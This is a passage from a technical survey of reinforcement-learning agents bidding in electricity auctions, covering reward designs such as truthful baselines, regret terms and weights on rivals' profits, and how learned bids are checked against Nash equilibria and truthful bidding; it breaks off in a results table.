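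### Subtracting the profit from truthful bidding

A researcher who wants to know what strategic bidding adds might reward only the gain over truthful bidding, which can be defined in two ways. Let u(b, r) be a generator's profit when it bids b and its rivals bid r. Let c be its truthful bid and r* its rivals' truthful bids.

gain over its own truthful bid = u(b, r) − u(c, r)

gain over an all-truthful market = u(b, r) − u(c, r*)

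The researcher computes the first baseline by rerunning the auction with only this generator's bid changed to its cost, and the second by rerunning it with every generator bidding its cost. Both baselines are €1,000 when B and C bid their costs, but they differ once these rivals bid above cost. Suppose B bids €60 and C bids €70. A's best bid is then €69, just below C's, and bidding its cost would earn it €4,000.

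| | A bids €69 | A bids €115 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | €4,410 | €2,850 |
| Gain over its own truthful bid | €410 | −€1,150 |
| Gain over an all-truthful market | €3,410 | €1,850 |

The first gain is what A earns from its own markup. The second also includes what A earns because B and C raised their bids. In the equilibrium where B bids €49 and A bids its cost, A's first gain is zero and its second is €1,900.

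The difference between the two bids is €1,560 in every row of the table. Neither baseline depends on the bid A is choosing, so subtracting either one lowers every bid's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a single round, an agent rewarded for its gain over truthful bidding therefore has the same best bid as one rewarded for profit.

The subtraction can still make learning steadier. Suppose B and C bid their costs in ordinary hours and €60 and €70 in good ones, and A can't tell which is coming. A bid of €20 earns A €1,000 in an ordinary hour and €4,000 in a good one, while a bid of €49 earns €2,610 or €4,000. If A tries €20 in a good hour and €49 in an ordinary one, the worse bid looks better. If the reward is instead A's gain over its own truthful bid in the same hour, €20 always scores zero and €49 scores €1,610 or zero, so €20 never scores higher. The all-truthful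 baseline doesn't help here, because it is €1,000 in both kinds of hour, but it does help when demand or fuel costs vary.

The mathematics of actor-critic methods leads to the same result. ASSUME's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* gives the direction in which the actor adjusts its network as the average of

∇log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, Q(s, a) is the expected reward, and ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the network's weights change. Subtracting a baseline V(s) from Q changes this average by −V(s) times

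Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting V(s) from the reward leaves the average adjustment unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1. Individual adjustments vary less if V(s) rises and falls with the reward. PPO already subtracts an estimate of the usual reward in each situation, so a truthful baseline adds most when it reflects something the agent cannot observe, such as its rivals' current bids.

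In the simple Q-learning example, subtracting a baseline from the reward also affects which bids A tries. With profit as the reward and no exploration, A would have kept bidding €20, its first bid. If the reward is the gain over truthful bidding, the entry for €20 stays at zero, the same as the entries for bids A has not tried. If A chooses at random among equal entries, it keeps trying new bids until one earns more than €1,000.

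### Ratios, clipping and later rounds

Dividing by the truthful profit instead of subtracting it can change the best bid. Suppose A must choose one bid for three hours. B and C bid their costs in two of those hours, and €60 and €70 respectively in the third.

| Total over three hours | A bids €49 | A bids €115 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | €9,220 | €8,550 |
| Profit minus own truthful profit | €3,220 | €2,550 |
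| Sum of profit ÷ own truthful profit | 6.22 | 6.41 |

A would bid €49 to earn the most money but €115 to get the highest ratio of profit to truthful profit. Dividing by truthful profit makes a euro count four times as much in an hour when truthful bidding earns €1,000 as in one when it earns €4,000. The ratio is also unusable for B, whose profit is zero when everyone bids truthfully, and it becomes erratic when truthful profit is small. In Pan and colleagues' five-company market, truthful bidding earns the companies £6,900 a day in total and the learned bids earn £395,000, or 57 times as much. A small change in the assumed costs could greatly alter that multiple while barely affecting the difference of about £388,000.

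Clipping, which replaces every reward above some limit with the limit itself, can also erase differences between bids. ASSUME's tutorial suggests capping outliers if a few extreme rewards dominate training. If the programmer capped A's gain at €1,500, bids of €48, €49 and €104 to €115 would all earn the same reward, so A could settle on either €48 or €115.

A curved reward has a similar effect without a sharp limit. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *MARS-DA*, train a controller that divides the output of a 100 MW gas plant between the day-ahead and real-time markets. To discourage gambling on rare windfalls, they subtract a term that grows with the square of the profit π:

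reward = π/1000 − 2.5 × (π/100)²

If π is in dollars, this reward peaks at a profit of $2 an hour and is negative above $4, so the plant would score better by standing idle than by earning $1,000. The formula makes more sense with profit in thousands of dollars, which puts the peak at $2,000. Even then, an agent would prefer a guaranteed profit of $2,000 to a guaranteed $3,000.

Subtracting the profit from a truthful bid can give the agent the wrong incentive when today's bid affects later rounds. Suppose B and C bid €60 and €70 in the round after a high bid from A, and otherwise bid their costs. A high bid then raises A's best possible profit in the next round from €2,850 to €4,410. But it also raises A's profit from a truthful bid in that round from €1,000 to €4,000, so the most A can gain over bidding truthfully falls from €1,850 to €410. An agent that takes the next round's reward into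 account would therefore try to keep its rivals' bids low, even though this reduces its next-round profit by €1,560.

The all-truthful baseline avoids this problem because it depends only on demand and costs. However, the researcher must simulate the truthful market in its own run, starting from the first period. In *PowerZooJax*, for example, a plant's output in one half-hour limits how much it can change in the next, so a truthful rerun that started each half-hour from the plant's actual output would still reflect its earlier strategic bids.

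### The regret term in ASSUME

The reward in ASSUME's tutorial looks like another subtraction, but it does change the best bid. The program first calculates the extra profit the plant would have made by selling its unused capacity at the price that actually occurred:

missed profit = max[(price − c) × (capacity − sales), 0]

reward = profit − k × missed profit

The tutorial calls the missed profit an opportunity cost. The factor k is 0.1 if the plant sells more than its minimum output (the lowest level at which it can run) and 0.5 otherwise. The developers chose the higher value to discourage plants from standing idle when they could have run profitably. They chose the lower one to limit the penalty for the plant that sets the price, which often sells only part of its capacity for reasons outside its control. When the price is below cost, the missed profit is zero, so the plant is not penalized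 for staying off.

The term helps the agent learn whether staying off was a mistake, which profit alone doesn't show. A plant whose bid is too high to be accepted earns zero whether the market price was above or below its cost. Suppose demand is 110 MW and A bids €60. B and C cover demand at a price of €50, so A sells nothing and makes no profit. Its reward is −1,500, because it could have sold 100 MW at €30 above cost and k is 0.5.

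The effect on market power is easier to see after rearranging the formula. When the price is above cost, the missed profit is what the plant would earn by selling its full capacity at that price, minus its actual profit. Substituting this gives

reward = (1 + k) × profit − k × (price − c) × capacity

The last term works as a baseline, but one that rises with the price. If A sets the price, a higher bid raises its own baseline. With k = 0.1, A's scores are

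at €49: 1.1 × 2,610 − 0.1 × 29 × 100 = 2,581

at €115: 1.1 × 2,850 − 0.1 × 95 × 100 = 2,185

So A now prefers €49, and any k above about 0.038 would reverse its choice. At €115, the formula compares A with a plant that sells 100 MW at that price and earns €9,500. A could not have earned this by offering its idle 70 MW at cost, because the price would have dropped to €30. The regret term treats the price as given, so it penalises A for the withholding that made the price high.

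If A's minimum output were 30 MW, selling exactly 30 MW would trigger the higher k of 0.5. Each extra euro on the price would add €30 to A's profit and €35 to its penalty. Its score at €115 would be −475, compared with 1,000 for a truthful bid.

The regret term works like a forward contract. Taking out the factor (1 + k), which does not affect the ranking of bids, leaves

(price − c) × [sales − k/(1 + k) × capacity]

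This is the profit of a generator that has already sold the share k/(1 + k) of its capacity at cost. The share is 9% for k = 0.1 and 33% for k = 0.5. The markup condition becomes

p − c = [D(p) − k/(1 + k) × capacity] / |D′(p)|

just as Holmberg and Newbery subtract the contracted quantity from residual demand. Take the earlier seller with a cost of €20 that loses 1 MW of sales for every euro on the price, and suppose its capacity is 80 MW. Its most profitable price was €60. With k = 0.1 its best price falls to about €56, and if k were always 0.5 it would fall to about €47. The reduction isn't necessarily unrealistic, since real generators often have contracts for most of their output. But anyone comparing the results with a model of pure profit maximisation needs to allow for it.

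A price of €115 can still be an equilibrium under ASSUME's reward, despite the regret term. A prefers €49 only because C bids €50, which lets A set a fairly high price while still selling 90 MW. If C instead bids €45, which is below its cost, A has to bid €44 or less to undercut it. A bid of €44 scores 2,136, less than the 2,185 A gets at the cap. C loses nothing by bidding €45, since A sets the price at €115 and C sells all its output. Whether the regret term lowers prices therefore also depends on what the rivals have learned.

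The tutorial's trained agent bid just below the cost of the next plant, which is consistent with this analysis. But the tutorial does not train a second agent with k set to zero, so it does not show how much of the restraint comes from the regret term.

The regret used in no-regret learning accounts for how the price responds to the bid, and it ranks A's bids in the opposite order. *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a one-round version of this regret. It estimates the highest reward an agent could have obtained by clearing the market for evenly spaced bids across the permitted range, then searching around the best one.

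| A's bid | Profit | ASSUME's missed profit | Regret with the price responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €1,000 | €0 | €1,850 |
| €49 | €2,610 | €290 | €240 |
| €115 | €2,850 | €6,650 | €0 |

The 2023 paper uses regret to judge training, not as a reward. Profits are a poor measure of progress when agents compete, because they can fall as the agents learn to undercut each other. If every agent's regret is zero, the bids form a Nash equilibrium. Abate and colleagues found that one bidder's average regret could fall even as its profits fell. Penalizing this kind of regret would not change A's best bid, because the highest profit A could obtain does not depend on what A actually bids.

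ASSUME finally divides the reward by the maximum bid price times the plant's capacity, to keep it roughly between −1 and 1. For A the divisor is 11,500, which turns 2,581 into 0.22. Dividing every hour's reward by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Since version 0.5.6 (December 2025), however, the divisor has used the capacity available at the time instead of the maximum, according to ASSUME's *Release Notes*. A euro earned when half the plant is out of service now counts twice as much as one earned at full capacity. As with ratios, this can change the outcome when one policy has to serve different hours.

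### A penalty for bidding above cost

A programmer who wants truthful bids can penalise the markup directly:

reward = profit − φ × (bid − c)

where φ is the penalty in euros for each euro of markup. If φ is below about 3.6, A still bids €115. Between 3.6 and about 55.5 it bids €49, and above that it bids its true cost. The penalty has to be very large to produce truthful bids, because each extra euro between €31 and €49 earns A another €90.

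This penalty depends on the bid, while the regret term depends on the price, so they affect different behaviour. If A bids €29, the price stays at €30, but A still incurs the penalty. If B raises the price to €49 while A bids its cost, A collects €2,900 and incurs no penalty.

An agent that can choose its quantity can avoid the penalty. If A offers 89 MW at cost and withholds the other 11 MW, it raises the price to €50 and earns €2,670, as with the stepped bid described earlier. It incurs no penalty because its markup is zero. ASSUME's regret term would penalise the missing 11 MW, but with k = 0.1 it would deduct only €33. A programmer who wants to prevent market power this way would have to penalise physical withholding as well.

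Truthful bids learned under a large φ would also not be evidence about the market's own incentives. ASSUME's tutorial warns against hard-coding preferred behaviour into the reward, because agents trained this way often fit one scenario too closely and perform poorly in others. A more basic objection is that a real generator does not pay φ unless a regulator charges it, and the regulator would need to know the generator's cost.

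### A weight on rivals' profits

The last reward adds a fraction w of the rivals' profits to A's own:

reward = A's profit + w × (B's profit + C's profit)

At a cap of €115, A already prefers to bid the cap, so the weight only strengthens that preference. A cap of €100 is a more informative test, because a purely selfish A then bids €49.

| Cap of €100 | A bids €49 | A bids €100 |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit | €2,610 | €2,400 |
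| B's and C's profits | €1,140 | €7,200 |
| Customers' payments | €7,350 | €15,000 |

Bidding the cap costs A €210 and brings its rivals another €6,060. A therefore prefers the cap, which doubles what customers pay, if it values a rival's euro at more than about 3.5 cents (w > 210/6,060 ≈ 0.035). The threshold is low because the higher price applies to all the electricity A's rivals sell, while A loses only on its own reduced sales.

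A programmer can introduce a weight like this into a simulation by accident. Programmers often give cooperating agents a single shared reward, as Pan and colleagues do for twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads that reduce losses on a local network. Giving competing generators their total profit as a shared reward would set w to 1 and make them a cartel. A real company might put some weight on a rival's profit because it owns shares in the rival, and economists have estimated such a weight from bids in Australia.

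Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, changed a learner's reward, though not in an electricity market. Two firms sold similar products. The established firm followed a fixed pricing policy it had already learned, while the newcomer used a neural-network version of Q-learning, trained on market records and its own recent experience. When the newcomer was rewarded only for its own profit, it learned to exploit the established firm. When its reward also gave weight to the other firm's market share, it reached what the paper calls a collusive equilibrium. It learned quickly in both cases.

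Calling an agent with a positive w collusive can be misleading. Unlike a seller in tacit collusion, such an agent may hold back even in a single auction with no prospect of retaliation, because it values its rivals' profits. High prices from such an agent are therefore not evidence that selfish agents would learn to collude.

### Experiments that vary the reward

Very few electricity-market experiments change only the reward. No published study seems to train generators on their gain over truthful bidding. *PowerZooJax*, for instance, uses truthful bidding only as a benchmark after training. The algebra suggests that training on this gain would lead to the same best bids as training on profit, at least when rounds are independent, though perhaps after less training.

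*MARS-DA*, by Chen and colleagues, comes close to the missing experiment by training three agents with different rewards on the same market data. The first agent's reward is its profit multiplied by the share of output it sells a day ahead, minus a penalty for the share it leaves to the real-time market. The second has the opposite reward. The third, the controller with the curved reward, blends the other two agents' decisions. But in the simulation the plant earns historical prices regardless of what it offers, so the rewards can change where it sells its output but cannot make it profitable to raise the price.

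In *Multi-Agent Deep Hedging*, Eschenbaum, Greber and Szehr (2025) simulate trading between neighbours who both consume and produce electricity, in a market where agents can influence prices. They compare self-interested learning agents with a central planner that maximises the whole community's welfare. The self-interested agents learned to withhold capacity. This is evidence that the objective matters, but the planner also replaces many separate decision-makers with one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

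A cleaner test would be easy to run. In *ASSUME*, Harder, Miskiw and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator that lets users write their own reward functions and has handled more than 150 learning agents. A researcher could train the same agents in the same market with k at 0, 0.1 and 0.5, or with several weights on rivals' profits. The researcher should compare the resulting profits and prices rather than the reward scores, because the same bid can score 2,581 under one reward and 2,610 under another.

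Such a test would also have to separate the reward's effect from the difficulty of finding the best bid. With profit as the reward, A's best bid is €115, but an actor that starts near cost and moves in small steps will probably stop at €49. With the regret term, €49 is the best bid. Both agents could end at €49, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the reward makes no difference. Starting some runs at higher bids would help, but only if the agents also explore widely enough. With k = 0.1, A's score still rises by €23 for every euro added to its bid between €51 and the cap, so an actor that starts in that range and takes only small steps will climb to €115 under either reward.

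## Simulations of small markets with a calculated equilibrium

In a small enough market, researchers can calculate a Nash equilibrium and check whether learning agents reach it. This is a stricter comparison than one with truthful bids, because the equilibrium price is often above cost. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) notes that researchers must compute the market's Nash equilibria to show that a learned price is higher than competition would produce.

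The market has to be small because each extra bidder multiplies the number of possible outcomes. Two bidders with five possible bids each produce 25 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Five bidders with ten possible bids each produce 100,000, and ten such bidders produce ten billion. Checking whether one combination is an equilibrium is much easier. With five bidders and ten possible bids each, it takes 45 trials, because each of the five bidders has nine other bids to try while the rest keep theirs fixed.

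### Iterative best response

Researchers usually look for an equilibrium by iterative best response, also called diagonalization. They start from a set of bids, often truthful ones, and calculate the first generator's most profitable bid while holding the others fixed. They repeat this for each generator in turn until a full round changes no bids. If every calculation found the best possible bid, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

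Each calculation is awkward because the operator clears the market differently for every bid. Abate and colleagues replace the operator's problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, which merges the bidder's and operator's problems into one. They note that if a bidder has only a few possible bids, it is simpler to clear the market once for each bid.

In the three-generator market with a demand of 150 MW, the equilibrium the method finds depends on which generator moves first. If bids start out truthful and A moves first, A's best response is to bid €115, and the method stops there. If B moves first, it bids €49, and the method stops there instead. Both are equilibria, but a researcher who ran the method once and found €49 might wrongly conclude that agents bidding €115 were bidding above the equilibrium.

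The method can also cycle without settling. Suppose A and B update at the same time, and each returns to its true cost whenever several bids would earn it the same. From truthful bids, A moves to €115 and B to €49. A then does better by returning to its true cost of €20, because B's bid would keep the price at €49. B returns to its true cost of €30, because A's bid would keep the price at €115. Both bids are now truthful again and the cycle repeats, even though the market has two equilibria. In Tang and Jain's congested networks, where no equilibrium in fixed bids exists, the method cannot settle whatever order the bidders update in.

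Researchers who calculate an equilibrium in rounds need a starting point and a stopping rule. *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025) starts with each storage owner assuming that its rivals neither charge nor discharge. The calculation stops when strategies and profits change by less than preset amounts between rounds. Other starting points could lead to other equilibria.

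Iterative best response also assumes that each generator knows its rivals' bids, which real generators don't know. It is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't describe how companies would arrive at their bids.

### Early simulations

The first simulations of learning traders used a different benchmark. *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market* (Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion, 2001) simulated an auction in which both buyers and sellers bid. The auctioneer paired the highest bid to buy with the lowest offer to sell and set the price for that pair halfway between the two. The simulations covered nine combinations of trader numbers and capacities, with three or six traders on each side.

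The traders learned by a rule that the economists Roth and Erev based on experiments with people. Each possible price had a score, and the trader picked prices with probabilities proportional to their scores. After each round, all the scores shrank a little, and the profit from the chosen price raised its score. In the original rule, a round without a trade shrank every score by the same proportion, so the probabilities stayed the same and the trader learned nothing from the failure. Nicolaisen and colleagues changed the rule so that an unsuccessful price lost more of its score than the others.

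They compared the traders' profits with those in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone trades at the single price that balances supply and demand at true costs and values. They expected sellers to do better when there were fewer of them or when buyers wanted more electricity, but sellers did not do better in either case. With 10,000 rounds of learning, the traders realized at least 94% of the possible gains from trade on average in every combination. Buyers and sellers shared these gains in nearly the same proportions as the auction rule would have produced with truthful offers.

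In one combination, the cheapest seller had a marginal cost of $11 and sold 40 MWh. At the competitive price of $14, it would make a profit of $120. If everyone made truthful offers, halfway pricing would pay it $24 for half its output and $14 for the rest, for a profit of $320. By asking just under $16, it could make about $420. Of that roughly $300 gain over the competitive profit, $200 would come from the pricing rule and only about $100 from asking more than its cost. Profit above the competitive level is therefore not enough to show that a seller has learned to exploit its market power.

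Later, Nanduri and Das calculated market-power indices from learned bids, and Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007) studied withholding by generators that used Q-learning.

Schell and Chang (2019), in *Bidding Strategy Simulation in the Day Ahead Electricity Market via Reinforcement Learning*, compared Q-learning with a full list of Nash equilibria. Two generators on a standard 30-point test grid each chose among five markups, from zero to $80. Four of the 25 combinations were equilibria, and the learners found three of them within 3,000 trials. One generator found a profitable bid after about 200 trials and later moved to a better one, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped the simulation. They estimated that real companies would need more than a year of experimenting to reach these outcomes.

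### Five bidders with a no-regret algorithm

Abate and colleagues tested whether no-regret learning leads to the calculated equilibrium. Five bidders, each with a capacity of 700 MW, supplied a fixed demand of 1,148.4 MW, taken from one hour in western Denmark in August 2023. Each bidder had a marginal cost that rose with its output, and could offer its true cost curve or one of nine others, almost all more expensive.

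The bidders used an algorithm called Hedge, which gives each of the ten offers a weight and picks offers with probabilities equal to their weights. After each auction, the bidder calculates what every offer would have earned against its rivals' actual bids. It then multiplies each weight by

exp[−η(1 − u)]

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Here u is the offer's profit on a scale from 0 to 1, and η sets the speed of learning. The value of η that theory recommends for ten offers and 200 rounds is about 0.30. An offer that would have earned nothing then loses about 26% of its weight in one round, relative to an offer that would have earned the maximum.

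Iterative best response converged in four rounds. The researchers confirmed by enumeration that the result was a Nash equilibrium, but did not show that it was the only one. They then ran 200 auctions 15 times for each combination of strategies and reported the average social cost in the final auction.

| Bidders 1–4 | Bidder 5 | Social cost | Compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | €19,419 | −20% |
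| Truthful | Hedge | €21,085 | −14% |
| Truthful | Random | €21,332 | −13% |
| Best response | Best response | €24,408 | – |
| Hedge | Hedge | €26,162 | +7% |
| Hedge | Random | €28,799 | +18% |
| Random | Hedge | €29,292 | +20% |
| Random | Random | €35,763 | +47% |

When all five bidders used Hedge, the social cost was 7% above the equilibrium and 35% above the truthful level. The paper shows clearing prices only as curves, but reports that they can also exceed the equilibrium. Abate and colleagues conclude that electricity markets may be exposed to more market power than classical analysis suggests.

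The table gives good reasons to doubt that conclusion. Random bidding produced the highest cost, even though random bidders learn nothing and exploit nothing, because most of the available offers are expensive. Bidders using Hedge also choose partly at random, especially early on, so some of the 7% may be due to unfinished learning.

The case with one learner shows how large this effect can be. The researchers tried all ten of Bidder 5's available offers and confirmed that the truthful one was best when the other four bid truthfully. If Bidder 5 had finished learning, the social cost would therefore have returned to €19,419. After 200 rounds, the cost was still 9% higher, which is a larger gap than that between five Hedge bidders and the equilibrium.

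"Social cost" is also unusual here because it is calculated from the submitted offers instead of the true costs. When B bids €49 in the three-generator market, production still costs €3,500 an hour, but the social cost calculated from bids rises to €4,450. An increase in this measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that expensive plants have replaced cheap ones.

Truthful bidding was Bidder 5's best choice also because the ten offers it could choose from did not include a small enough markup. With the published costs and truthful rivals, Bidder 5 earns about €725 by bidding truthfully. If it could offer its output at €1.30 above cost, it would earn about €800. But the smallest markup among the ten doubles the rate at which its offer rises with output and also adds €1 per MWh, and would earn it only about €695.

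Another problem is that the paper's costs and demand give a social cost of about €14,800 under truthful bidding, not the published €19,419. The code is public and might explain the difference.

### Three generators with centralised training

Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Day-ahead Electricity Market Bidding*, tested the multi-agent form of DDPG, which uses centralised training. Their market had nine 60 MW generators on a 30-point grid. Three learned to bid, and the other six always bid their marginal cost of $50 for the block they offered. The learners could bid between 1 and 1.5 times that cost and could change their bids by at most 10% from one hour to the next. The researchers trained the learners on PJM demand for June 2019 and tested them on demand for July.

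Without line limits, all three learners learned to bid at cost and earned exactly what they would have earned by bidding truthfully. This was an easy test because the six truthful generators could supply 360 MW at $50, while demand stayed below about 280 MW. The three learners could not have raised the price even if they had acted together.

The researchers then limited two lines to 10 MW each, which gave generators 2 and 3 market power. The table shows profits in thousands of dollars, and its last two columns cover a single test day.

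| Generator | Truthful, July | Learned, July | Learned, one day | Iterative best response, one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 572 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 890 | 1,314 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 1,143 | 1,844 | 63.8 | 60.7 |

Generator 2 learned to bid the maximum at peak hours, when the lines were most likely to be full. The other two bid at cost and benefited from the higher prices. Generator 3's profit rose the most, by 61%, much as B and C gain most when A bids €115. The average increase was 41%.

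This is good evidence of market power, because the markup appeared only when the lines could fill up. The size of the increase is less informative, because generator 2's bid stopped at the researchers' chosen limit of 1.5 times cost. A higher limit might have produced a larger markup.

The evidence that the agents reached an equilibrium is weaker. Their profits on the test day were within about 9% of those from iterative best response, but similar profits don't guarantee similar bids. In the three-generator market, A's profit is almost the same in both equilibria, although the price in one is more than double the price in the other. Comparing all three generators' profits makes such a mismatch less likely to go unnoticed, but comparing their bids and prices hour by hour would have been a better test. Du and colleagues also argue that no generator would gain by changing its bid. They report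 testing this in simulation for generator 3, which lost profit when it also bid high at peak hours.

Iterative best response took 212 seconds for one day, while the trained agents produced bids for all 31 days in 160 seconds. That makes the agents about 40 times as fast per day, not counting training time.

Du and colleagues also trained independent learners. The centrally trained agents earned on average 18% more than ordinary DDPG agents and 39% more than agents using a neural-network form of Q-learning. The researchers took this as a sign of better learning, but when several sellers compete, higher profits can also mean that they are failing to undercut each other when doing so would be profitable.

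*A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses the same algorithm to simulate bidding in a framework for deciding where to build power lines. It describes the learned bids as "Nash-like". How close they are to an equilibrium matters to planners because a line's apparent value depends partly on how much generators would raise their bids without it.

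### Learning in a changing environment

An independent learner's past results go out of date when its rivals change their bids. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

In *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) used two measures to show why this is easy to miss. The prediction error is the difference between the profit an agent predicts and the profit it receives. The optimality deficit is the extra profit the agent could earn with its best bid if its rivals kept their policies. Like the one-round regret described earlier, it is zero for every agent in a Nash equilibrium.

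Suppose A bids €115 while B and C bid €60 and €70. A predicts a profit of €2,850 and receives that amount, so its prediction error is zero. But it could earn €4,410 by bidding €69, so its deficit is €1,560. A's bid and profit may stay the same for thousands of rounds, which makes training look finished.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues found this pattern in a simple auction where agents chose among 30 combinations of price and quantity. A single learner ended with almost no prediction error and almost no deficit. When three learners competed and were given all the relevant costs and capacities, their prediction errors were also close to zero, but their deficits were not.

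The researchers then let two DDPG agents choose any price, in a market where either could meet all the demand. A DDPG agent learned well as a monopolist and against a rival that always bid at cost, but two DDPG agents trained against each other did not reach the equilibrium. Agents with centralised critics came much closer, with smaller prediction errors and deficits.

In a third market, each agent chose both price and quantity, and neither could meet all the demand alone. The independent learners earned more than the centrally trained ones, the reverse of what Du and colleagues found. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues warn that a market designer could mistake these higher profits for market power. But they did not calculate the equilibrium for this market, so their results do not show how far either pair of agents was from it.

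A centralised critic helps because it can store a separate value for each combination of an agent's bid and its rivals' bids. These values stay correct when the rivals change their bids. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues prove that a table of these values converges to the true profits. The proof requires that every combination with a wrong value keeps occurring and that each update reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion.

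They present this as a guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, but knowing the true profits is not enough. In the earlier example of simultaneous best responses, A and B knew their profits exactly and their bids still cycled. Centralised training removes one cause of failure, but researchers still have to check whether the final bids form an equilibrium.

Bids may also fail to converge when bidders use different learning algorithms. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) studies a different kind of auction, in which bidders receive shares of a resource in proportion to their bids. It proves that certain learning rules converge to the only equilibrium when all bidders use the same rule. When its simulations combined two rules in the same auction, the bids sometimes appeared not to converge. Competing power companies would probably not all use the same software, so simulations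 with identical agents may make learning look more stable than it would be in practice.

Lincoln, Galloway and colleagues point out in *Comparing Policy Gradient and Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that methods such as Q-learning can fail to converge, even with a single learner, when a neural network replaces the table of values. They therefore compared these methods with ones that adjust the bidding policy directly.

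### Testing the result by retraining

In a larger market, researchers can test the learned bids without calculating an equilibrium. They freeze all the agents but one, retrain that agent, and see how much more it can earn. If no agent can gain much, the bids are close to a Nash equilibrium. Xu and colleagues did this for ten generators on a 39-point grid, with ten-step bids, line limits and restrictions on how quickly plants could change their output.

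Retraining brought no gain for six of the ten generators. The largest gain was $2,548 on a profit of $201,244, or 1.27%, and the average was about 0.2%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bids were close to an equilibrium.

The test can only detect improvements that retraining finds. All six generators recorded as having no gain earned slightly less after retraining, and one earned 2.7% less. That generator could have done better by keeping its old bids, so retraining missed a policy that was already known. This shortfall is more than twice the largest gain the test found. The true gains could therefore be larger than the reported ones, although a large and obvious improvement would have been hard to miss in all ten cases.

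Retraining is still much better evidence than a flat profit curve. In Xu and colleagues' separate test with one learner, sorting, clipping and similar fixes for stepped bids led to stable profits 31–33% below the maximum. With sorting and clipping, the agent offered much of its capacity near the price cap. This looked like an exercise of market power, but the agent could have earned much more with other bids.

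### Explaining a price above the equilibrium

When agents settle on a price above the calculated equilibrium, researchers should first check whether any agent could gain by changing its bid. If none could, the agents have found another equilibrium, and the higher price can reflect unilateral market power. If one could, that agent may still be learning, or it may be forgoing that gain, as in tacit collusion.

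Longer training can help distinguish these cases. In Xu and colleagues' ten-generator market, the average price and total profits fell during roughly the first 200 training episodes and then stabilised, with the price at about $46–47. A researcher who stopped early would have overestimated the generators' market power. If the price stays high, the next step is to restart the agents from different bids, since they may reach different equilibria.

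Researchers should also repeat the simulation with more closely spaced bids. Suppose the three generators can bid only multiples of a quarter of their costs. B bids €60, C bids €62.50 and A bids its true cost. C cannot profit by undercutting B, because its next lower bid is €50, which would bring the price down to C's cost. A and B cannot gain by changing their bids either, so €60 is an equilibrium. With whole-euro bids, C could bid €59 and earn €450, and the equilibrium would disappear. The widely spaced bids also remove the original equilibrium at €49, because the highest bid B can make below €50 is now €45, and at that price A would rather bid the cap.

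Profits higher than those in the calculated equilibrium are also hard to interpret. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) reviews a study in which companies with a single plant earned more with learning agents than in the calculated equilibrium. The higher profits could mean that the agents found a more profitable equilibrium, or that their rivals were still making mistakes.

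These checks take a lot of computation in larger markets, because each one requires more training or many more market clearings. Researchers who simulate larger markets often use truthful bids as the benchmark instead, as Pan and colleagues do in their day-ahead market.

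## Simulations that measure learned bids against truthful bids

In a market with dozens of generators, researchers cannot check every combination of bids for an equilibrium. If each of 66 generators could choose among 21 multiples of its cost, there would be about 10⁸⁷ combinations. Iterative best response would be quicker, at 1,320 market clearings per round for each simulated day, but it could cycle or stop at any of several equilibria. It would also find only one bid per generator, while a trained agent can vary its bid with the situation. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* describes the full problem as intractable in general, because no agent knows the others' strategies, which keep changing.

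Truthful bids are a much easier benchmark to compute, since the researcher only has to clear the market once more with every generator bidding its cost. Comparing learned bids with this benchmark shows how far they raise prices and profits, but not whether the increase comes from unilateral market power, collusion or poor learning.

### When agents cannot bid below cost

Poor learning matters because many simulations do not let a generator bid below its cost, so any mistake pushes its bid above the truthful level. Both of Pan and colleagues' simulators, *PowerMarketJax* and *PowerZooJax*, have this floor. So does *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets*, where the lowest available action is the truthful bid.

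Suppose the three generators from the earlier example may bid between 1 and 2 times their cost. They are untrained, and each bids the midpoint of its range, 1.5 times cost. The bids are €30, €45 and €75. With demand at 150 MW, B sets the price at €45 instead of €30, and total profits rise from €1,000 an hour to €3,250. A researcher who compared this with truthful bidding would find a 50% price increase, although the generators had learned nothing. If the permitted range were 0.5 to 1.5 times cost, the same generators would bid truthfully, because the midpoint would equal their cost.

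An untrained neural network typically outputs numbers near zero, which many simulations translate into the middle of the bid range, so agents are likely to start there. Researchers can measure this bias by testing the agents before and after training. If the trained agents bid no higher than the untrained ones, they did not learn to raise prices during training.

### Five companies on a small grid

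The five companies in *PowerZooJax* each own one plant on a five-point grid and offer three blocks of output at rising prices in each half-hourly auction. Pan and colleagues trained them with PPO five times, each with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and tested each result on 30 days. They compared the learned bids with three fixed strategies: truthful bids, the maximum markup, and a markup halfway between.

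| Strategy | Total profit per day | 95% interval | Price at high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | £6,934 | £6,412–7,432 | – |
| Middle markup | £302,972 | £297,376–309,015 | about £50/MWh |
| Learned | £395,030 | £291,174–499,652 | about £45/MWh |
| Maximum markup | £597,864 | £587,181–609,873 | about £75/MWh |

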